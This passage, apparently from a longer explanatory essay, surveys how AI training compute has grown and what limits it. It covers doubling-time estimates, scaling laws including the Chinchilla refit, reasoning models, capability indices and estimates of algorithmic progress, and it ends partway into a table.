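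The compute used in the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months almost as soon as OpenAI published that trend. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

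OpenAI's and Lyzhov's results both depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero because there were only a handful of very large systems to measure. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also separated out a group of unusually large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of their day. Compute within that group then doubled only about every ten months. On this reading, OpenAI had mistaken the jump from ordinary systems to very large ones for a steady trend, and Lyzhov had measured the slower growth after the jump. For 2012 to 2017 alone, the larger sample gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure.

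The third era is doubtful because Sevilla and colleagues chose its models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards, and because the ten-month figure comes from 16 models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update with three times as much data, dropped the idea and used a simpler rule, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out. It also left out AlphaGo Zero and a close relative, AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute went on simulating games to produce training data. By this method, frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year after about 2018, more slowly than before, or 3.3-fold if the two Go programs are included.

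The reason growth slowed around 2018 is uncertain. A plausible explanation, which Epoch AI offers without much confidence, is that early deep-learning experiments were tiny compared with the hardware already available. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards, and a laboratory that wanted a hundred times as much computing power could use more of the chips it already had. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build.

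As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in computing power for language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The table gives the main measurements in the same units.

| Measurement | Systems | Years | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 15 well-known large systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11× |
| Lyzhov | Largest training runs | 2018–2021 | over 3 years | under 1.3× |
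| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release, without two Go programs | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | Largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The best way to test the later growth rates is to check them against models whose training compute has been estimated. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. This match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers already had the GPT-4 figure when they fitted the trend. Using only data from before GPT-3, they would have had to choose between rates of about three- and sevenfold a year. Grok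 4 is a better test because it came out after that study, and fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives almost exactly its estimated 5 × 10²⁶.

No larger training run has become public since Grok 4, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Fivefold growth is well established until early 2025 but is more of an extrapolation after that.

### How much of the growth did money buy?

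A training run can grow by using more chips, using faster chips or lasting longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Together these multiply to about 3.6-fold, a little below the directly measured 4.2-fold, because the data for many models cover only some of the three factors. Extra chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a quarter.

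*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gets a similar result by comparing whole training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026, each about eight times as fast. The Abilene site would have about 160 times the raw speed of the GPT-4 system, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year over four years. Epoch AI finds that training times for large language models have also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so the total computing used in training would grow about fivefold a year (3.55 × 1.4).

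This growth comes from both higher spending and cheaper computing. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar rises about 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured fivefold. At that rate, compute doubles about 2.4 times a year, and higher spending accounts for 1.8 of those doublings, or about three-quarters of the growth.

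The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip figure starts only in 2023. Performance per dollar has also grown unevenly since then. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI has elsewhere used an estimate of 1.35-fold a year for performance per dollar, which would raise spending's share of the growth in compute to about four-fifths. Under either estimate, higher spending contributes far more than better performance per dollar. Five years at the current rates would multiply the cost of a training run by about 525 and the computing power per dollar by about seven.

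Cheaper chips made AlexNet possible on a student's budget, without investors. But most of the growth in computing power since then happened because companies chose to pay for it, so that growth was at least as much a result of the revival in AI funding as a cause of it.

### Three predictions of the end

The earliest warnings were about cost. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from a rough cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary runs. Compute was rising tenfold in slightly less than a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By Carey's calculation the cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in the formula makes these intervals slightly too long, which matters by only a few months.)

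Carey assumed a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of national output, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, and the trend could then last five or six years. If specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper, it could last three or four years more. Carey concluded that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years.

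Carey presented these as upper limits, and they held. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that the trend would continue for another five years, but he was wrong. The trend stopped before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million by Lyzhov's estimate, about the same as AlphaGo Zero three years before. Some companies could have paid for a training run hundreds of times bigger but did not yet think it was worth it.

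Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise at the start of 2022 and gave three reasons why growth would soon slow:

- **Cost.** On the 3.4-month trend, a single training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the whole US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If the computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move back by less than a year.
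- **Chips.** By the end of 2025, one model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.
- **Coordination.** The biggest models no longer fitted on one chip. Nvidia and Microsoft had trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread across 280 of them, and traffic between the chips threatened to hold everything up. Some experts doubted that developers could spread the work much further.

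They were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not continue, but it had already ended. They wrote that it had gone on "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but their own figures contradict this. They estimated that GPT-3 used 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, and OpenAI had estimated 300,000 times for AlphaGo Zero, so the record had doubled only once in two and a half years. When Grok 4 came out, its compute was about a thousandth of what the old trend implied.

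Lohn and Musser's larger forecast turned out worse. They expected progress to come mainly from better algorithms and from adapting existing models, with much smaller increases in compute, and advised governments to prioritize talent over computing power. Instead, developers went from using 4,480 GPUs to using about 24,000 for GPT-4 and about 100,000 for the frontier models of 2024, and Grok 4 used some 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. *Summary of Scaling AI*, published later by Georgetown's CSET, still judged that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. The mistake was to treat the end of one exceptionally fast trend as the end of fast growth. Even fourfold growth a year is faster than the spread of mobile phones in the 1980s, which peaked at about twofold a year.

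In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be physically possible by 2030 if companies were willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. That would exceed the computation used to train GPT-4 by roughly the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. Epoch AI estimated each limit separately.

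| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Electric power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computer system | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays arise because a network's layers have to run in order, forwards and then backwards, and signals take time to travel between chips. Larger batches spread this waiting time over more examples, but beyond a certain size each extra example improves the model less.

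Growth has kept up with this forecast so far. Compute would have to grow only about threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

### The limits at the end of 2026

The 16,000 chips used to train Llama 3.1 needed about 27 megawatts of power, or 1,700 watts each, counting cooling and other equipment. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power required by a factor of 24. The larger run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of what all American data centres were using in 2024.

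Sites of this kind have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI puts the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (called xAI before it merged with SpaceX), with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running the whole site for a hundred days at one-third utilisation would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than eight times Grok 4's total. The need for power makes growth slower and more expensive but has not stopped it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Worldwide, AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of capacity by Stanford HAI's latest count, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

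**Chips.** The 2024 study's central estimate was that a single training run could have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by 2030. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of 17 to 20 million. If that stock doubled every year, it would exceed 500 million by the end of 2030. Supply is currently growing faster than that, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Supply is also vulnerable because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

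Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and they are the source of growth most likely to stop contributing soon. A developer who starts a very long run commits to today's methods and chips, while a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that on current trends developers will reach this limit around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, growth would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

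**Data.** The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use of the same material. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. The estimate spans a fiftyfold range because it is hard to judge which text is good enough to use. Stanford HAI reports that some leading researchers believe high-quality text has already run out, and cites projections that it will run out between 2026 and 2032. Text written by AI models has not made up for the shortage. Mixing it with real text can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but does not produce a better model in the end.

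None of these limits is likely to stop growth before 2030, but the leading labs' growth could slow as their share of the world's AI chips rises. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the total was still less than half with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems and other services. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for the world as a whole. A company can keep growing faster than the world total only until it has most of the chips.

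If two companies with a fifth of the total kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. It could happen sooner, based on the latest figures. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two companies grew fourfold a year and the world total 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by around the middle of 2029. They also need the same chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated that AI's electricity went in roughly equal parts to training, experiments and running finished models. A lab could therefore make one training run larger by cutting back elsewhere, but not every year.

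After that, the labs' computing power could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Fourfold annual growth would require spending on chips and data centres to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips kept improving at the present rate. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Three more years of growth at that rate would take it to nearly a fifth. AI revenue could not support that unless AI had made the whole economy grow much faster.

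Forecasters disagree about how soon growth will slow, even within one organisation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth will probably last until 2030, and lists investors' mood, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the things most likely to interrupt it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns from one before funding the next. Calculations based on the labs' share suggest that growth will slow towards the end of the decade, to perhaps two- or threefold a year. If spending stopped rising altogether, the computing power of each year's new chips would grow only as fast as chips improve, which currently means doubling every 1.7 years, close to the pace of the half-century before AlexNet.

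## Why do models improve when they are trained with more computing power?

Companies kept paying for larger training runs partly because they could predict, within limits, how the extra computing power would change a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. These predictions come from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs and then extend to larger ones.

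For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.30, and one that gave it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. The overall loss is the average over a long text. It cannot reach zero, because many different words can follow a phrase such as "she opened the", and no amount of training will let a model predict with certainty which one a particular writer chose.

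### Power laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger shares of the same data, choosing a suitable network size for each share. The experiments, run at the Chinese company Baidu, took roughly 50 years of GPU time. In translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition, each doubling of the data cut the error by a fixed percentage, a relationship known as a power law.

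That percentage varied a lot between tasks. In speech recognition, twice the data cut the error by about 19 per cent, so halving the error took about ten times as much data. In predicting the next word, twice the data cut the loss by only 4.4 per cent, and halving the loss at that rate would take almost 40,000 times as much text.

Changing the design of the network moved the whole curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. Because the slope was so shallow, even a small downward shift reduced the loss as much as adding a lot of data would have. When Hestness and colleagues switched to a better training procedure for predicting text letter by letter, the loss fell by about 5 per cent at every data size, as much as they would have gained from 1.7 times as much text.

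In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI did the same kind of work on Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law with model size, data or training compute, provided that neither of the other two was limiting the model. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5 per cent, and using ten times the compute cut it by 11 per cent. The shape of the network mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a similarly sized one with 48 narrower layers. If the compute law held at today's scale, fivefold annual growth in compute would lower the loss by about 8 per cent a year.

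There is still no settled explanation for why the curves take this form. Eric Michaud and colleagues offer a plausible one in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suggest that text contains a huge number of separate patterns, some very common and most very rare, and that a network learns the common ones first. A bigger network has room for more patterns, and more text includes enough examples of the rarer ones to learn from. Each new pattern helps less often than the last, so the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

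### Gopher and Chinchilla

Developers can use extra compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured bigger models, recommending that ten times the compute go towards a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely built models this way. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and the Microsoft and Nvidia model had nearly twice as many, but both were trained on roughly as much text as the smaller GPT-3.

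Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that models such as GPT-3 were much too big for the compute used to train them. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models. In one set of experiments, they varied the model's size at each of nine fixed amounts of compute to find the best size for each. A very small model has too few parameters to make good use of the text, and a very large one uses up the compute before it has been trained on much text, so the best size is somewhere in between. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

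The earlier result was wrong partly because Kaplan's team used the same schedule of step sizes for every model. A training run changes the parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones later, and the model reaches its best loss only after the steps have shrunk. The team took its figures for shorter training from partway through longer runs, when the steps were still large, which made short training look worse than it is. Most of the team's models were also very small.

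Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

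To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
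| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was already so large that its limited size added only 0.05 to its loss, while its limited training text added five times as much. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.03, but its extra training text lowered it by 0.09.

A fall from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the typical probability given to the right token rises from about 13.6 to 14.4 per cent. This small improvement came with a larger one on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also took much less computing power to run.

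But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the formula itself was wrong. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got different constants. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, because it averaged the errors when it should have added them up. One of the team's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse still. The published uncertainty ranges were also implausibly narrow. Ranges that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

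The corrected formula is

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The new fit predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model, Chinchilla, still has the lower predicted loss, but by less than half the margin in the original fit. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the team's other two methods. The new fit implies about 20, which agrees with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the practical advice is still sound.

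Other changes probably explain some of Chinchilla's success. On one collection of web text, its loss was 3.5 per cent lower than Gopher's. The original formula predicts a difference of 2.8 per cent, and the corrected one predicts 1.3 per cent. Chinchilla also used a better training procedure, which had helped in the team's smaller tests.

Developers now often deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but does not account for the cost of running the model. A company with many users may prefer to spend more on training a small model that is cheap to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

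### "The Bitter Lesson"

In a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, had argued that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed the same pattern. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but a more general method that made better use of growing computing power then overtook those programs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

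Go fits this well, since AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks work well because people designed them to recognise a pattern wherever it appears in an image. People were still supplying knowledge, but now by designing the network and labelling the data. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as it had. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, objected that learning from data alone works only where data is plentiful, or where a simulator can produce it, as in Go. With little data, or in situations unlike the training examples, a system needs some built-in knowledge of how the world works.

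I think an experiment from 2020 by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google helps to settle how far each side is right.

 

Researchers trained Transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks, to recognise photographs. The Transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge substituted for data, as Welling's argument implies, but stopped helping once there was enough data, as Sutton's implies. Brooks was right that cheaper chips alone would not provide the computing power needed, but companies made up the difference by spending more.

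### From loss to useful abilities

Customers pay for what a model can do, which is much harder to predict than its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

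Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and only a completely correct answer counts. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time, independently of the others, scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic largely disappeared. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

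This is a good explanation of many of the sudden jumps, but they still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one error may not run. A finer measure can sometimes give advance warning of a dangerous ability. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But somebody has to think of the ability and build a suitable test for it first.

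Tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that the best MMLU score rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 to 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores cannot legitimately go much above 93 per cent, and the test no longer separates the best models.

To compare models over longer periods, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 tests, or benchmarks. It rates models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale, much as chess ratings can apply to both players and puzzles. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, near the bottom when the model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, halfway up when they are equal, and near the top when capability is far above. Two models tested on different benchmarks can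 then be compared through other models tested on both.

Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person.

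### Did scaling hit a wall in 2024?

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger training runs were producing smaller improvements than AI companies had expected. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "there is no wall".

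Scaling laws had always implied diminishing returns. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. For the Chinchilla model, that lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, and another tenfold increase lowers it only to 1.89. A scaling wall would mean the loss was falling more slowly than predicted.

Pretraining loss kept falling. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures published by Anthropic, puts the model's pretraining loss about 3 per cent below that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. GPT-4.5's ECI score of 138 was the highest of any model without reasoning training up to then, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 143. Pretraining still worked, but another large increase in it was no longer the best way to make models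 more capable.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. After ordinary pretraining, it is trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks where the code must pass a set of tests.

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a problem and four of them reach the right answer. Each correct solution earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, for an average of 0.25. The training rule makes the four above-average solutions more likely and the other 12 less likely. Useful reasoning habits, such as checking a step or trying another approach, become more common without anyone having to demonstrate them, because they appear more often in correct solutions.

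The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its solutions became much longer.

Developers can spend extra compute on reinforcement learning, or on letting the trained model write more before it answers. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model showed scores on the AIME, a math exam, rising with both uses of compute, although each further gain required multiplying the compute again.

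Later studies found limits to both approaches. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small model with extra computation for each question could beat one 14 times larger on easy or medium problems. On the hardest problems, extra pretraining helped more. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues let a model attempt real programming repairs many times. It solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. A repair counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests, so without an automatic check, someone still has to find the correct answer among the attempts.

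The most systematic study of scaling in reinforcement learning is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for which Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that as computing power increases, success rates follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Some changes to the method only made the model reach its ceiling sooner, while others raised the ceiling. With a stable method, they could use the early part of a run to predict the result of a much longer one, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

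### Six points a year, then fourteen

The best models without reasoning training gained about 6 ECI points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. It rose from 137 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the length of task that models can handle, that length used to grow about 2.3-fold a year and now grows about sevenfold.

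DeepSeek's models allow an unusually clean comparison because the company built R1 on the same pretrained model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. V3 scored 133 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scored 140 less than a month later, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the old rate. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures showing a similar pattern at Anthropic, in response to a proposal to use loss to set limits on AI. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own version of the index, which is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, concludes that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

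Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best score overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. About half of the recent progress in these models therefore seems to have come from outside pretraining, though the split may differ at the leading companies.

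The size of the acceleration is less certain than the two growth rates suggest. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. *General capability*, a forum post, argues that equal gains on the index need not reflect equal gains in real ability, and that the way researchers choose and build benchmarks could make progress appear to accelerate.

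Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth showed none, although it had only about a year of earlier data. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check, such as giving legal advice or writing a good history.

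## How much of the progress is due to computing power and how much to better methods?

Researchers usually measure an improvement in methods by the computing power it saves. If they plot models' ability against training compute, the points form a rising curve. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because a model can reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this shift algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

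Suppose the best model of one year took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Over the next year, methods become three times as efficient, so a developer could match that model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer also trains with five times as much compute, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model will be as good as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the old methods. The two gains multiply, so "effective compute" has grown 15-fold. The simplest way to divide the credit is to count doublings. Fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings and threefold growth about 1.6, so compute produced 59 per cent of the year's progress and methods 41 per cent.

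The split depends on how fast methods improve, and published estimates run from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

### From 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year

The lowest figure comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of newer networks, mostly from public code, until each was as accurate as an AlexNet they had trained themselves, and counted the operations each needed. The most efficient, a 2019 network called EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. Efficiency therefore improved 1.7-fold a year over the seven years between the two networks. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

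The 44-fold gain depends somewhat on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found faster gains in Go and translation, so the gain measured at AlexNet's accuracy may not be typical of the rest of the field. They estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. Growth in compute accounted for about 80 per cent of that increase, measured in doublings.

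*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measured progress statistically instead of by retraining models. It fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with an added term that let efficiency improve steadily over time. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold improvement a year and about 20,000-fold over the whole period. But newer models were usually bigger, and the companies with the most compute may also have had the best methods, so the effects of compute and better methods are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that this could make the estimate wrong by close to a factor of ten.

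Ho and colleagues tried to get around this problem in their work on combining benchmarks by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Models of the same generation share their methods but differ in compute, so differences in their scores show the effect of compute alone. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on the paper's scale. Leading models also gained about 0.30 points a year that growth in compute could not explain. At 0.39 points per tenfold increase, that gain is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given score sixfold each year. This estimate varies by generation, from fivefold for the first and fourfold for the second to 20-fold for LLaMA 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 to 50.

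The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher on the forum LessWrong. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. Along these lines, the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently, the next one to reach it makes progress look faster than it was. In an extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which implies an absurd 240 million-fold improvement a year.

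The objection is fair, but the effect was still 16- to 26-fold at some ability levels without those models. Scher's question is also slightly different. A company catching up can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, so the computing power it needs should fall faster than the computing power needed to advance the frontier.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains after pretraining. The table's last column applies each rate to the earlier example, with compute growing fivefold a year.

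| Estimate | Models | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Methods' share of progress |
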